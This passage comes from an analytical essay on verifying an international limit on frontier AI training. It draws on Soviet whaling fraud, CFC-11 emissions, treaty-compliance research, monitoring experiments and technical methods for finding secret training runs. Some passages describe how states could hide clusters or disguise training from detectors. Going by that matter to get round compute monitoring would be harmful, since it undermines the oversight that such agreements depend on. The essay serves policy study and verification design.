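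| Species | Antarctic, reported | Antarctic, true | North Pacific, reported | North Pacific, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humpback | 2,710 | 48,721 | 4,680 | 7,334 |
| Sperm | 74,834 | 116,147 | 132,505 | 157,680 |
| Blue | 3,651 | 13,035 | 858 | 1,621 |
| Right | 4 | 3,368 | 11 | 681 |
| Minke | 17,079 | 49,905 | 686 | 689 |
| Sei | 33,001 | 59,327 | 11,363 | 7,698 |
| Fin | 52,931 | 44,960 | 15,445 | 14,167 |
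| All, including other species | 185,768 | 338,336 | 169,615 | 194,177 |

Overall, the reports left out a third of the whales caught. In the Antarctic, the fleets declared only one humpback in 18, but they declared more fin whales than they caught. *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific* explains such over-reporting as a way to hide catches of illegal species. Ivashchenko and Clapham consider the reasons unclear and suggest that the fleets may have needed to match their declared catch to the products they sold.

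The Soviet fleets falsified the sex and length of whales as well as the number. In the North Pacific they killed many undersized female sperm whales and reported them as males. The IWC concluded that whalers were taking too many males and cut the minimum length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to shift the catch toward the smaller females. But females were already more depleted than males, so the false reports led the IWC to make the damage worse. False reports could do similar harm under an AI limit. If a developer understated the computation used for a powerful model, regulators would underestimate how much such models needed and might set the threshold in the wrong place.

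The cheating also hurt honest whalers. Two Soviet fleets took about 25,000 humpbacks in the Antarctic between 1959 and 1961, and shore stations in Australia and New Zealand had to close because too few whales were left to hunt.

The orders came from the Soviet state, whose planners set production targets without regard to how many whales remained. Crews that met the targets earned bonuses of 25% to 60% of their salary, and the next year's target was often whatever the fleet had just achieved. Soviet inspectors sailed with the fleets and recorded violations candidly in secret reports. In 1966 they found that one fleet had killed 4,391 of its 6,006 whales in violation of the rules and had still missed its target. In 1968 another inspection team received two telegrams at once, a condemnation of illegal catches and a request for 12,000 more tons of raw products. When the inspectors tried to enforce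 the rules, production fell, and they received instructions to help meet the plan.

Soviet planners had set targets that their whaling fleets could not meet legally. They were not trying to gain a lead over Norway or Japan that would let them dictate terms, so their motive differs from those in most models of cheating. A government could sign an AI limit in good faith and face the same problem if its ministries kept demanding growth that required larger models.

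### Suspicion without proof

In the 1950s Soviet delegates often argued for lower catch limits. Norwegian whalers said in 1960 that the Soviet Union supported the limits because they restricted only its competitors.

Other clues pointed to cheating. Soviet fleets returned identification tags that scientists had fired into two humpbacks, but reported finding them in a sperm whale and a fin whale. Three scientists assessing whale stocks for the IWC found the Soviet data so erratic that they ignored most of it. The Soviet Union also sent four fleets to the Antarctic to catch a share that two could easily have caught. Other countries may have attributed the extra fleets to the inefficiency of the Soviet economy. A government might find an equally innocent explanation if a rival built far more data centres than its declared training required.

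Nobody formally objected at the IWC, which had no procedure for reporting another country's violations. The Norwegians also feared that an accusation would make the Soviet Union leave. But they had little idea of the scale of the violations, so the failure was partly in detecting them and partly in responding to them.

### Seventeen years without observers

In the mid-1950s, Norway proposed putting international observers on whaling ships, but the scheme began only in 1972. The Soviet Union first refused to discuss it while Norway and the Netherlands were outside the convention. It then wanted to wait until governments had ratified an agreement on national quotas, and later demanded a larger quota for itself. At one point its commissioner said that observers on Soviet ships should come only from communist countries. Japan also helped delay the scheme. A secret Soviet report from 1961 explains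 the resistance: 60% of the whales the Soviet fleets killed in the Antarctic were taken in violation of the rules, and observers would end those catches.

The observer scheme was weak when it finally started. Japan and the Soviet Union placed observers on each other's ships at a time when Japan was buying Soviet whale meat. Some Japanese observers knew about illegal catches and kept quiet, and Soviet crews fooled others. According to Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought*, a boat that had caught a protected whale would radio ahead so the factory ship's crew could distract the observer for the half hour it took to cut up the whale. The Soviet fleets illegally killed at least 17 blue whales in the scheme's first year.

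Even so, the large-scale illegal catches stopped in 1972. This is encouraging for AI because it suggests inspectors can deter most cheating even if they miss some. Inspectors under the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues would also have a better motive than the Japanese observers did, since the United States and China would each want to catch the other cheating.

### How scientists recovered the figures

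The deception became known because some Soviet biologists had saved the evidence. Most of the whaling fleet kept one set of records for the IWC and another with the true catches, according to KCAW's *The secret history of Soviet whaling* (2014). *Science* reports that one biologist hid records in his potato cellar, and that another, Yuri Mikhalev, lost his job after complaining about the false data. In 1993, some 45 years after the cheating began, the biologist Alexei Yablokov confessed on his country's behalf to 1,500 scientists, as described in the foreword to *The Truth About Soviet Whaling*, a memoir by the Soviet whaling scientist Berzin.

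Researchers then found declassified industry reports in Russian archives and interviewed former whalers. The resulting catch figures are fairly precise. *Soviet catches of whales in the North Pacific* gives a minimum of 190,183 whales for that region, or 195,783 with an estimate for years without true data on sperm whales, a difference of only 3%.

The true Soviet records also provided evidence of cheating by Japan. In *Stretching the truth*, Clapham and Ivashchenko compared the real lengths of sperm whales from one Soviet fleet with the lengths Japan reported for the same years, and concluded that Japan had falsified its figures. Ivashchenko and Clapham suggest that the full extent of Japanese cheating may stay unknown without large political changes in Japan.

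### A banned gas over eastern China

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers once used widely to make insulating foam. It damages the ozone layer, and governments agreed to phase it out under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. The protocol has banned production of CFC-11 worldwide since 2010.

CFC-11 has no natural source and survives in the air for decades, so scientists can calculate how quickly its concentration should fall if nobody makes more. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) reported that emissions had risen instead of continuing to decline, and estimated the unexpected emissions at 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000.

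Experts disagreed about how much harm this did. NOAA, the American government agency that led the research, warned in its 2018 summary, *An unexpected and persistent increases in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, that the emissions were offsetting part of the protocol's gains. EFCTC, a trade body for the fluorocarbon industry, replied that they added only about 1% to the chlorine in the stratosphere and would not significantly delay the ozone layer's recovery.

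The global figure could not show where the gas came from, so researchers used measurements from monitoring stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, which sometimes receive air from eastern China. They combined these with weather data and computer models of how pollution travels. *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*, the researchers' account in Dialogue Earth, says that the extra gas came mainly from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher between 2014 and 2017 than before.

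That is just over half of the estimated global increase. Eastern China's share would be almost 90% if the true increase was 8,000 tonnes, but less than 40% if it was 18,000. According to The Conversation (2019), gaps in the monitoring network make it harder to trace the remainder.

Journalists and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already reported that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11. The measurements could not confirm which industry was responsible, according to the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions*, but the gas probably came from new production. Chinese authorities found and closed some illegal factories.

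The emissions then fell. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021) estimates that the region released 5,000 tonnes in 2019, give or take 1,000, compared with about 7,200 a year before the rise. The decline is good evidence that the new production had largely stopped, but weaker evidence of how much gas the factories had made, because foam traps CFC-11 and releases it slowly, and some of it may escape for decades.

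The Chinese government could act against these companies without admitting that it had broken a promise, whereas the Soviet government would have had to expose and punish its own ministry. Similarly, under an AI limit, a government might be glad to learn that a company had trained an illegal model, but a government that had ordered the training would deny it, and could blame a company if caught. Air samples cannot show what officials knew, and evidence of a training run might not either.

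### The air kept a record

CFC-11 from every factory on Earth mixes in the atmosphere and stays there for decades, so scientists can estimate the world's total emissions from measurements at a few stations, without anyone's permission. Whaling left no comparable record in the ocean. The collapse of the humpbacks was a sign that something was wrong, but scientists were unsure how many whales there had been, and other countries had been killing them too.

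A secret training run resembles secret whaling because it leaves nothing in the air or sea for distant scientists to measure. The data centre uses electricity and gives off heat, but so does lawful computing. The lasting evidence is the model and the logs, and the cheating developer controls both. Outsiders might have to wait for a defector or a change of government, as they did with whaling.

Aarne and Petrie's reporting devices would create an artificial record, but a hidden cluster without the devices would not appear in it. Even a good record might arrive too late. Scientists published their evidence of the CFC-11 violation about five years after the violation began, and they needed another year to trace its source. That was fast enough for the ozone layer, which changes slowly, but a secret training run could finish in twelve days.

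### Why famous cases cannot give a rate

The number of known violations isn't enough to tell whether states usually cheat, because nobody has a complete count. If states secretly broke 20 of 100 treaties and outsiders discovered half of the violations, outsiders would know of ten. They would also know of ten if states had broken 40 treaties and outsiders had discovered a quarter of the violations. In 1990, a researcher relying on published evidence would have missed most of the Soviet Union's illegal whaling.

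The known cases are also an unrepresentative sample. The full extent of Germany's rearmament, Iraq's nuclear programme and the Soviet weapons and whaling programmes emerged only after the government responsible had lost a war or fallen. Governments that survive can keep their archives closed, so less of their cheating is likely to be known. *Illegal Whaling for Humpbacks by the Soviet Union in the Antarctic, 1947-1972* states that many environmental treaties are still poorly monitored.

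A clean record should therefore reassure a government more when its monitoring is more likely to catch cheating. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 50% chance that Beijing is cheating. If its monitoring would catch cheating 90% of the time, finding nothing should lower that estimate to 9%. If it would catch cheating only 10% of the time, the estimate should fall only to 47%.

Compliance is also hard to count, because it rarely makes news. Newspapers don't report that a country has gone another year without building a banned missile. A list of famous violations leaves out all the years in which countries complied.

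### States choose which promises to make

Even a perfect count of violations would not show how states would behave under a more demanding treaty. By the mid-1990s a group of scholars had found that states generally keep their agreements with little enforcement. They blamed most violations on vague terms, limited capacity or changed circumstances. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted the finding but rejected the conclusion that enforcement hardly matters.

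Downs and colleagues use the analogy of a school official who cuts orchestra rehearsals by 75%, hears few mistakes at the next concerts and decides that rehearsals are useless. The orchestra may have chosen easier music. States likewise choose their treaties, and most of those treaties ask them to do little that they would not have done anyway. Downs and colleagues call the size of the change a treaty demands its "depth of cooperation".

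A model of a tariff treaty shows why deeper agreements are harder to enforce. Without a treaty, two states would each charge tariffs of 100%. If the treaty cuts tariffs by 5%, each state can deter the other from cheating by threatening to abandon the treaty for two periods. Deeper cuts bring larger benefits, but the temptation to cheat grows faster, so the threatened punishment must last longer. At about 37%, only the threat of ending the treaty forever is enough. For cuts deeper than that, no punishment is enough to deter cheating.

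Some historical evidence supports Downs and colleagues. The SALT II agreement of 1979 let the superpowers increase their nuclear weapons by 50% to 70%. Downs and colleagues also cite research finding that the Montreal Protocol at first mostly recorded CFC cuts that polluters were willing to make anyway. By contrast, they describe the interwar naval treaty as the most ambitious arms control agreement and the one with the most compliance problems. The serious CFC-11 violation also fits this pattern, since it came after the protocol had moved from cuts to a complete ban.

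They chose their examples to challenge a general claim, so the examples cannot show how common violations are. They also admit that their measure of a treaty's depth, meaning how much it changes what states do, is crude, because nobody knows exactly what states would have done without the treaty. The INF Treaty, for example, looks deep compared with the missile plans of the early 1980s, but less so if Gorbachev already wanted to cut his forces.

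Downs and colleagues also describe a demanding rule that worked. For more than two decades, an international limit on the oil that tankers could discharge at sea had little success, and ships released three to thirty times the legal amount. In 1978 governments began requiring separate tanks for ballast water, which made much of the dumping unnecessary. Port officials could check certificates and detain ships that did not comply, which cost owners about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect, although the tanks were expensive. Equipment was easier to check than conduct at sea, and detention was a heavy penalty. An AI agreement could similarly require reporting devices on every large cluster of chips and cut off supplies to anyone who refused, though a major power would be much harder to punish than a shipowner.

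A binding limit on frontier AI would require a large change from any government that otherwise intended to race, so good compliance with treaties that require little change is weak evidence that governments would comply with it. Governments that expected massive cheating would probably not sign, so the members of any limit that came into force would think they could enforce it. They might still be wrong, as the other whaling nations were.

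### What rate can anyone defend?

Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713. The best-known cases of secret cheating concern six agreements: the Versailles Treaty, the interwar naval limits, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the INF Treaty and the 1972 treaty on missile defence. Six out of 225 is less than 3%. Yet Koch and colleagues say that agreements nobody violated are rare, which implies a rate closer to 100%. The rates differ because the first counts only famous cases, while the second includes any breach by any member. The rate also depends on whether one counts agreements or members. Iraq's secret programme makes the Non-Proliferation Treaty a broken agreement, but Iraq was one of well over a hundred members.

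Neither figure is a defensible estimate of the chance that the United States or China would cheat on an AI limit. The record does show that when a government badly wanted what a treaty prohibited and no outsider could check, it sometimes cheated on a huge scale for decades. The Soviet Union did so with whales and biological weapons. A government that relied on an unverified AI limit would therefore be rash to put the chance of cheating near zero, though it has no good historical reason to treat cheating as certain.

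How much this uncertainty matters depends on the payoffs. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs, a state should keep to the limit unless it is almost sure that its rival will cheat, so it could decide without knowing precisely how likely cheating is. In the earlier stag hunt, it needs to know whether cheating is more likely than not, which the historical record cannot settle. In a prisoner's dilemma, an estimate of the rival's honesty would not help, because the state does better by cheating whatever its rival does.

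## Experiments, surveys and simulation games

Laboratory experiments can test on a small scale how monitoring affects cooperation. Researchers pay people to play a prisoner's dilemma many times and vary how well each player can see what the other has done. They can't do the same with historical cases, such as by rerunning the 1920s with better inspectors to see whether Germany would have kept to the Treaty of Versailles.

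### When a betrayal may be an accident

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) had 384 volunteers at Harvard play a game anonymously over a computer network. In each round, a player could spend 2 points to give a partner a larger benefit, or do neither. After each round, the pair had a seven-in-eight chance of playing another together. Otherwise, both moved on to new partners.

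In the main version, the computer also reversed one move in eight. Players knew when it had reversed their own move, but they saw only their partner's actual move, not the intended one. A government would be in the same position if it discovered an illegal training run at a rival's company and could not tell whether the rival's leaders had ordered it.

Once players had some experience, they behaved as follows:

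| Benefit to the partner, for a cost of 2 | Cooperation in the first round | Cooperation in all rounds | Return to cooperation after punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 54% | 32% | 15% |
| 4 points | 75% | 49% | 18% |
| 5 points | 79% | 61% | 33% |
| 8 points | 76% | 59% | 32% |

Cooperation was much more common when the benefit was large enough for purely selfish players to sustain it. A benefit of 3 is too small, because the future rewards do not outweigh the temptation to defect. Raising the benefit from 5 to 8 made no further difference to cooperation.

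Players were slow to retaliate. With a benefit of 4 or more, they kept cooperating about two-thirds of the time after a partner's first defection. When the computer made no errors, only 42% did so, even with a benefit of 8. Many players said afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was an accident.

It was often sensible to assume that a defection was an accident. Suppose a player is 90% sure that a partner means to cooperate and 10% sure that the partner always defects. If the computer reverses one move in eight, a single defection raises the chance that the partner is a cheat to 44%, so an accident is still the likelier explanation. A second defection in a row raises it to 84%. Retaliating at once would also wreck most honest partnerships, because two players who always mean to cooperate have an 88% chance of at least one accident in eight rounds.

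Occasional errors did not measurably reduce cooperation. With a benefit of 8, players cooperated 78% of the time when the computer made no errors and 82% when it reversed one move in 16, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When it reversed one move in eight, cooperation fell to 59%. Camerer and colleagues later replicated the study successfully, according to *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications.

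Patience can be exploited, since a player who retaliates only after two defections in a row will never punish a partner who defects every other round. Some volunteers said they had cooperated at first and then defected, hoping that their partner would blame the computer. Too few did this for Fudenberg and colleagues to detect it in their estimates of players' strategies. A state could try the same under an AI limit by spacing out its illegal training runs and blaming each on a careless company.

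### Shared warnings and private ones

An AI agreement could give both governments the same inspection reports, or leave each to rely on its own spies. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, compared similar arrangements with 206 volunteers at New York University. Some players always learned what their partner had done. For the others, each round produced a report on each player's action that was wrong 10% of the time. Either both players saw both reports, or each saw only the one about their partner.

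| | Accurate reports | 10% wrong, shared | 10% wrong, private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the first round | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Cooperation after cooperating and getting a good report | 95% | 92% | 92% |
| Cooperation after cooperating and getting a bad report | 41% | 55% | 47% |
| Cooperation after defecting and getting a good report | 22% | 47% | 35% |
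| Estimated share of players who always defect | 31% | 19% | 27% |

Players who received private and sometimes false reports cooperated as often as players with accurate reports. Private reports should in theory make cooperation hardest, because a player who retaliates after a false report looks like an aggressor to a partner who never saw it. Sustaining cooperation should then require complicated strategies that involve some randomness. One popular approach among the players was to keep a rough running count of good and bad reports and defect only when the bad ones outnumbered the good.

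Sharing the reports may have helped, but the difference between 58% and 46% was not statistically significant in the comparison with private reports. It was significant in the comparison with accurate reports, but other experiments give little support for the idea that errors make people more cooperative. Fudenberg and colleagues found no clear change with a few errors and less cooperation with many, and an earlier study by Aoyagi and Fréchette found that cooperation fell as errors increased. There is better evidence that players are more patient when information is unreliable. This result appears in both experiments and in the version that Aoyagi and colleagues published in 2019.

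Price-fixing cartels offer some evidence from outside the laboratory that sharing information matters. Their members promise to keep prices high, but each is tempted to undercut the others in secret. Aoyagi and colleagues cite research on cartels in citric acid, lysine and vitamins, which worked hard to let every member see the others' sales. These companies could not ask a court to enforce their agreement, so they resembled states more than most business partners do.

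People are also more willing to act on information when it is accurate. A bad report cut cooperation by 54 percentage points when reports were always right, but by 37 points when they were shared and sometimes wrong. In another experiment, Matsushima and Toyama found that players with private reports reacted more strongly when those reports were more accurate. Iklé's worry about what happens after detection is therefore partly about the quality of the evidence. Better inspection of AI could deter cheating both by catching more of it and by leaving governments with fewer excuses to ignore what inspectors find.

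Even perfect information did not make everyone cooperate. In Gan's model a 32% chance of timely discovery is enough to deter cheating, yet nearly a third of the players whose partners saw every move still appear to have defected every time. They may have expected their partners to defect, which would have made defecting the best reply. Inspectors can show a government what its rival has done, but this may not change what the government expects the rival to do.

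### Why governments may be less patient

Players in these experiments risked little by being patient. In the New York experiment, a player who kept cooperating with a cheat lost 8 points a round compared with defecting too. If cooperation collapsed, each player lost 22.4 points a round. It therefore made sense to tolerate suspected cheating for a while rather than risk ending a good partnership by mistake. A player who guessed wrong could still recover and would soon meet a new partner.

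A government could be this patient about signs of a secret training run only if it expected any lead in AI to be short. If it feared a permanent lead, it might respond to the first ambiguous sign. The experiments therefore cannot show how much ambiguity an AI agreement could survive.

Unlike governments, the players also could not talk to each other, pay for better reports, demand an explanation or hide evidence. They were individuals playing for about $22 in one experiment and $33 in the other, whereas a government has agencies that disagree about the evidence and opponents who will accuse it of weakness. The players' reasoning probably does apply to governments, however. People who know that their information is unreliable wait for a second sign, and governments with weak evidence have done so too, as when some Western scientists accepted the Soviet explanation for the anthrax outbreak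 in Sverdlovsk.

### Would people give up a gain to deny one to a rival?

Surveys can test whether people care about relative gains by offering them deals that divide the benefits differently. Most of these surveys have asked about trade. In *Motivations for Choice*, Rousseau (2002) found that the importance of relative gains depended on a person's beliefs, the opponent and the situation. One of his questions described a trade agreement that would bring a small economic gain to the United States and a major one to Russia, China, Japan or Canada, with the country chosen at random. Opposing the agreement meant giving up an American gain to prevent a larger foreign one.

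His respondents, students at four American universities and members of the public in Virginia, were more willing to accept the deal with Russia or Canada than with China or Japan. This fits Powell's view that the same gap in gains can worry a state in one situation and not in another. But the foreign country always gained more, so the answers cannot show how many of those who rejected the deal would have accepted an equal one and how many simply disliked the partner.

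Mutz and Kim (2017), in *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,350 Americans. Each person read about one trade policy and rated their support for it on a four-point scale. Some read that the United States would gain jobs while its trading partner lost them, others that both countries would gain jobs, and the rest that the United States would lose jobs while its partner gained them.

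Average support was almost identical in the two versions where the United States gained, at 2.78 and 2.74, so on the whole people did not mind whether the foreign country gained or lost. They did object strongly to American losses, and only 22% favoured a policy that would eliminate one American job and create 1,000 abroad. People who believed that one country's gain in trade is another's loss preferred the foreign country to lose, as did people who thought some groups should dominate others.

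Psychologists call the extreme form of this preference "Vladimir's choice", after an Eastern European folk tale. God offers a peasant, Vladimir, any wish, on condition that his neighbour will get twice as much. Vladimir asks God to take out one of his eyes. In other experiments, some people accepted a smaller gain for their own group to stay further ahead of another group. Mutz and Kim did not test whether people would make this sacrifice, because the American gain was the same whether the partner won or lost.

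Their average result does not prove that people ignore relative gains, either. Someone might enjoy being ahead of a foreign country and also feel sorry for its workers. Grieco's formula can include this if *a* stands for goodwill toward the partner:

U = V − k(W − V) + aW = (1 + k)V + (a − k)W

If *a* equals *k*, the partner's gain or loss has no effect on support, however large *k* is. For example, if *k* and *a* are both 0.5 and America gains 1, the policy is worth 1.5 whether the partner gains 1 or loses 1. To separate the two motives, a survey must vary the gap without making anyone lose.

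Yeung and Quek (2022), in *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*, ran a survey during the trade war between the United States and China. When both countries gained, people wanted their own country to gain more. When the partner country lost, this preference no longer appeared, apparently because sympathy for the losers cancelled it out. The results were the same whether the survey named China as the partner or left the country unnamed, which is surprising given the politics of the time.

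A limit on AI that makes both countries safer benefits both, and people in these surveys did care who gained more when both sides gained. Voters in the leading country might therefore object to a cap that let the other country catch up, even if they had nothing against that country. Some scholars expect relative gains to matter more in security than in trade, so the objection could be stronger than in these surveys. Yeung and Quek also describe an experiment by Herrmann, Tetlock and Diascro in which Americans most wanted to restrict trade when a rich enemy was gaining more than the United States. Many Americans would probably see China as a rich enemy.

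### Asking the public about an AI limit

These surveys presented who would gain and who would lose as certain, and left out the possibility that the partner would cheat. A question about an AI limit would have to include that possibility. Otherwise, people who support a treaty with China and people who oppose it may differ only in whether they expect China to comply, and agree about what the government should do in each case.

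A better survey would tell some respondents that inspectors would catch nearly all cheating and others that they would miss half of it. It would also vary whether the two countries benefited equally or China benefited more. If support fell sharply with weaker inspection but hardly changed with unequal benefits, fear of cheating would be the main obstacle in public opinion. If support fell sharply with unequal benefits but hardly changed with weaker inspection, better inspection would do little to win people over. The survey could also vary whether the United States was free to resume training as soon as it caught a violation, to test whether a credible response makes people accept weaker inspection.

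Strong public support in surveys would be only a first step. Respondents can approve of a treaty without having to fund it or accept inspections, and they may change their minds once politicians start arguing about it. In the United States, the Senate must also approve a treaty by a two-thirds vote. Surveying experts would avoid some misunderstandings about chips and training runs, but experts know no more than the public about what the other government wants.

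### What a simulation game can test

Simulation games let people bargain, unlike the laboratory experiments. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing exercise about the future of AI, teams play governments and AI companies, and facilitators decide the consequences of their choices. Players can promise restraint, demand inspections, start secret projects and accuse one another. Such a game can reveal problems that a simple model leaves out, such as a government signing a limit and then finding that its own companies will not cooperate.

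The number of agreements that survive a game is much harder to interpret, because it depends on the rules. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, cheating is the better choice if the chance of discovery is below one in three. Sensible players will therefore cheat if facilitators roll a die and reveal a secret project only on a six, but comply if they reveal it on a four, five or six. Similarly, a designer who believes that superintelligence brings a decisive advantage will probably write that into the game. If players then race for superintelligence, they are responding to the rules, and their behaviour is not evidence that the belief is true.

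Players' incentives also differ from those of real leaders. Players know when a game will end, so they may break a promise in the last round without suffering for it. Some will take a risk just to see what happens. Experienced officials may play more realistically than students, but they also know that nobody will die if they are wrong.

Each game also counts as only one observation, however many people play, because the players all react to one another. If agreements collapsed in seven games out of ten, the true rate under the same rules could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Designers could learn more by running the same game many times with different groups and changing only the chance that inspectors find a secret project. If agreements collapsed just as often with good inspectors as with bad ones, that would suggest something other than fear of cheating was causing the collapses.

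## How likely a secret training run is to be found

The facilitators of a simulation game can choose how likely inspectors are to find a secret project. In reality, the chance depends heavily on the project's size, because somebody has to buy, house, power and cool its chips.

### How many chips a violation needs

Chips spend much of a real training run waiting for data, so an H100 works at only about 40% of its rated speed, or 4×10^14 useful operations a second. At that pace one chip completes about 3.1×10^21 FLOP in 90 days, so a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 3,200 chips. The other quantities grow in proportion:

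| Size of run | H100s needed for 90 days | Power | Cost of chips | Share of the world's AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 0.3 MW | $10 million | 0.002% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 3 MW | $100 million | 0.02% |
| 10^27 FLOP | 320,000 | 320 MW | $10 billion | 1.6% |

The power figures assume a kilowatt per chip, and the costs use the 2025 price of $500,000 for 16 chips. The last column treats each of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips as equal to an H100, which is only roughly true.

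*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international control of AI. Four of them cap training runs, one at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. A government enforcing the highest cap would be looking for a project that costs billions of dollars. Under the lowest cap, from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a violation could use no more electricity than many ordinary businesses do.

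But a run just over the cap would bring little advantage. On the earlier estimate, a run at ten times the cap would put a cheat about 11 months ahead, so inspectors enforcing a cap of 10^24 would worry most about hidden clusters of around 3,200 chips. Under a cap of 10^27, the equivalent cluster would have 3.2 million chips, about a sixth of the world's supply. Nobody could plausibly hide that many, but the higher cap would also allow much more powerful models.

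### Finding chips and buildings

New chips are easiest to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Inspectors at these companies' factories could track each chip to a registered data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be enough to control new supply, since no country could currently build a secret factory for frontier chips.

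Chips that already exist are harder to account for. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to the companies that own them. It attributes 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. That is an upper limit on the number someone might have hidden, and most of those chips are probably doing ordinary work. But a million chips could complete three simultaneous runs of 10^27 FLOP in 90 days.

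Knowing who owns a chip does not always reveal where it is. Epoch AI catalogues the largest AI data centres from satellite images and building permits. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the catalogue covers only 15% of the world's frontier chips, although a government with more staff and legal powers could do much better.

The AI Futures Project is 80% confident that if China started diverting chips a year before an agreement, it could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. That range, quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, would be about 20,000 to 280,000 chips at today's stock. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, says that the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips, which would leave about 300,000 unaccounted for.

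Even the lowest estimate, 20,000 chips, is six times what a run of 10^25 requires. The higher estimates are close to the 320,000 needed for 10^27. If these estimates are roughly right, tracking chips would rule out violations far above the highest proposed caps but could not rule out violations of the lower caps. The AI Futures Project says its members had different intuitions about secret projects and that it remains very uncertain.

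Satellite images are most useful for finding large data centres, because these need distinctive cooling equipment. A centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW and could fit in a 2,000-square-metre building, but it needs the kind of cooling towers usually found on much larger buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten report that an automated classifier found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. They caution that the 10 MW limit rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. In 90 days, 10,000 H100s can complete about 3×10^25 FLOP, so satellites alone would be a weak way to enforce a cap much below that.

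Electricity records are also less useful for finding small data centres than large ones. Researchers estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, few enough for analysts to examine each one. They estimate that there are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, and many other businesses use that much power.

All these methods work less well if the owner is trying to hide the cluster. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that in that case analysts could not rule out secret clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although one at the top of that range would be hard to hide. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart therefore recommend concentrating on chips and their supply chain instead of searching for secret buildings.

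### Checking declared data centres

Inspectors could start visiting declared data centres immediately, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Establishing what the chips are computing is much harder. Scher and Thiergart describe an accounting method in which a data centre logs its work, inspectors check the log, and the operator shows that the unexplained chip time is too little for an illegal run.

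This accounting has to be more accurate in a larger data centre. A run of 10^25 FLOP uses 6.9 million chip-hours. A centre with 100,000 chips has 216 million chip-hours available in 90 days, so the illegal run would use only 3.2% of them, and inspectors would have to account for about 97% to rule it out. Under a cap of 10^27, a centre of that size could not complete an illegal run in 90 days even if inspectors accounted for none of its chip-hours.

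Random checks can make the task manageable. If inspectors check each item with probability p, their chance of checking at least one of n bad items is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Aarne and Petrie use this formula for tampered reporting devices. Testing one device in 1,000 gives a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 tampered ones. Inspectors who examined one chip-hour in a million would have a 99.9% chance of examining at least one of the 6.9 million in an illegal training run. To detect the run, they would also have to recognise that the log entry for that hour was false.

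*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, relies on random checks of this kind. Network taps copy the data moving through the cluster, and the operator commits to a record that it cannot later change. Inspectors then examine a random selection of the data on computers with no outside connection. Cankaya writes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps on the link between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the centre's price. Traffic between the chips inside is much heavier, so operators would probably have to introduce taps there in stages.

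Electrical sensors could also detect secret training, and a prototype did well in a small test in November 2026. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip. A computer learned the current patterns of permitted work, then flagged anything different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods in which the chip was training a model, even when Kimpson had tried to disguise the training. During a day of monitoring, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds.

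Two other 2026 studies cited by Kimpson used detectors that learned from labelled examples of training and recognised it with 97% and 98% accuracy. Both detectors did worse against some disguises they had not encountered. Kimpson's method avoids this problem because it needs no examples of cheating, but it does need a complete and honest recording of permitted work, and it can fail without warning if the recording is corrupt. Kimpson's test also involved only one chip and a very small model, and nobody was adjusting the disguises to beat the detector, as a government trying to protect a secret programme would.

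None of these devices would reveal an undeclared cluster, and *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* explicitly leaves that problem out of scope.

### People who know

Interviews, whistleblowers and spies can reveal hidden clusters and false declarations. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

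A secret run is more likely to be reported when more people know about it. If 100 people know and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 63%. With 20 people, it is 18%.

The Soviet biological weapons programme suggests that such figures can be badly wrong. If each of Biopreparat's 30,000 employees had independently had a one-in-10,000 chance of telling a foreign government in any year, at least one would have done so in 95% of years. Yet no senior insider defected until 1989. Many employees may not have known what their work was for, and the rest lived under the same police state. Whistleblowing would probably work better in the United States than in China, so the American government might refuse to rely on a method that was more likely to expose American violations than Chinese ones.

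### What is ready now

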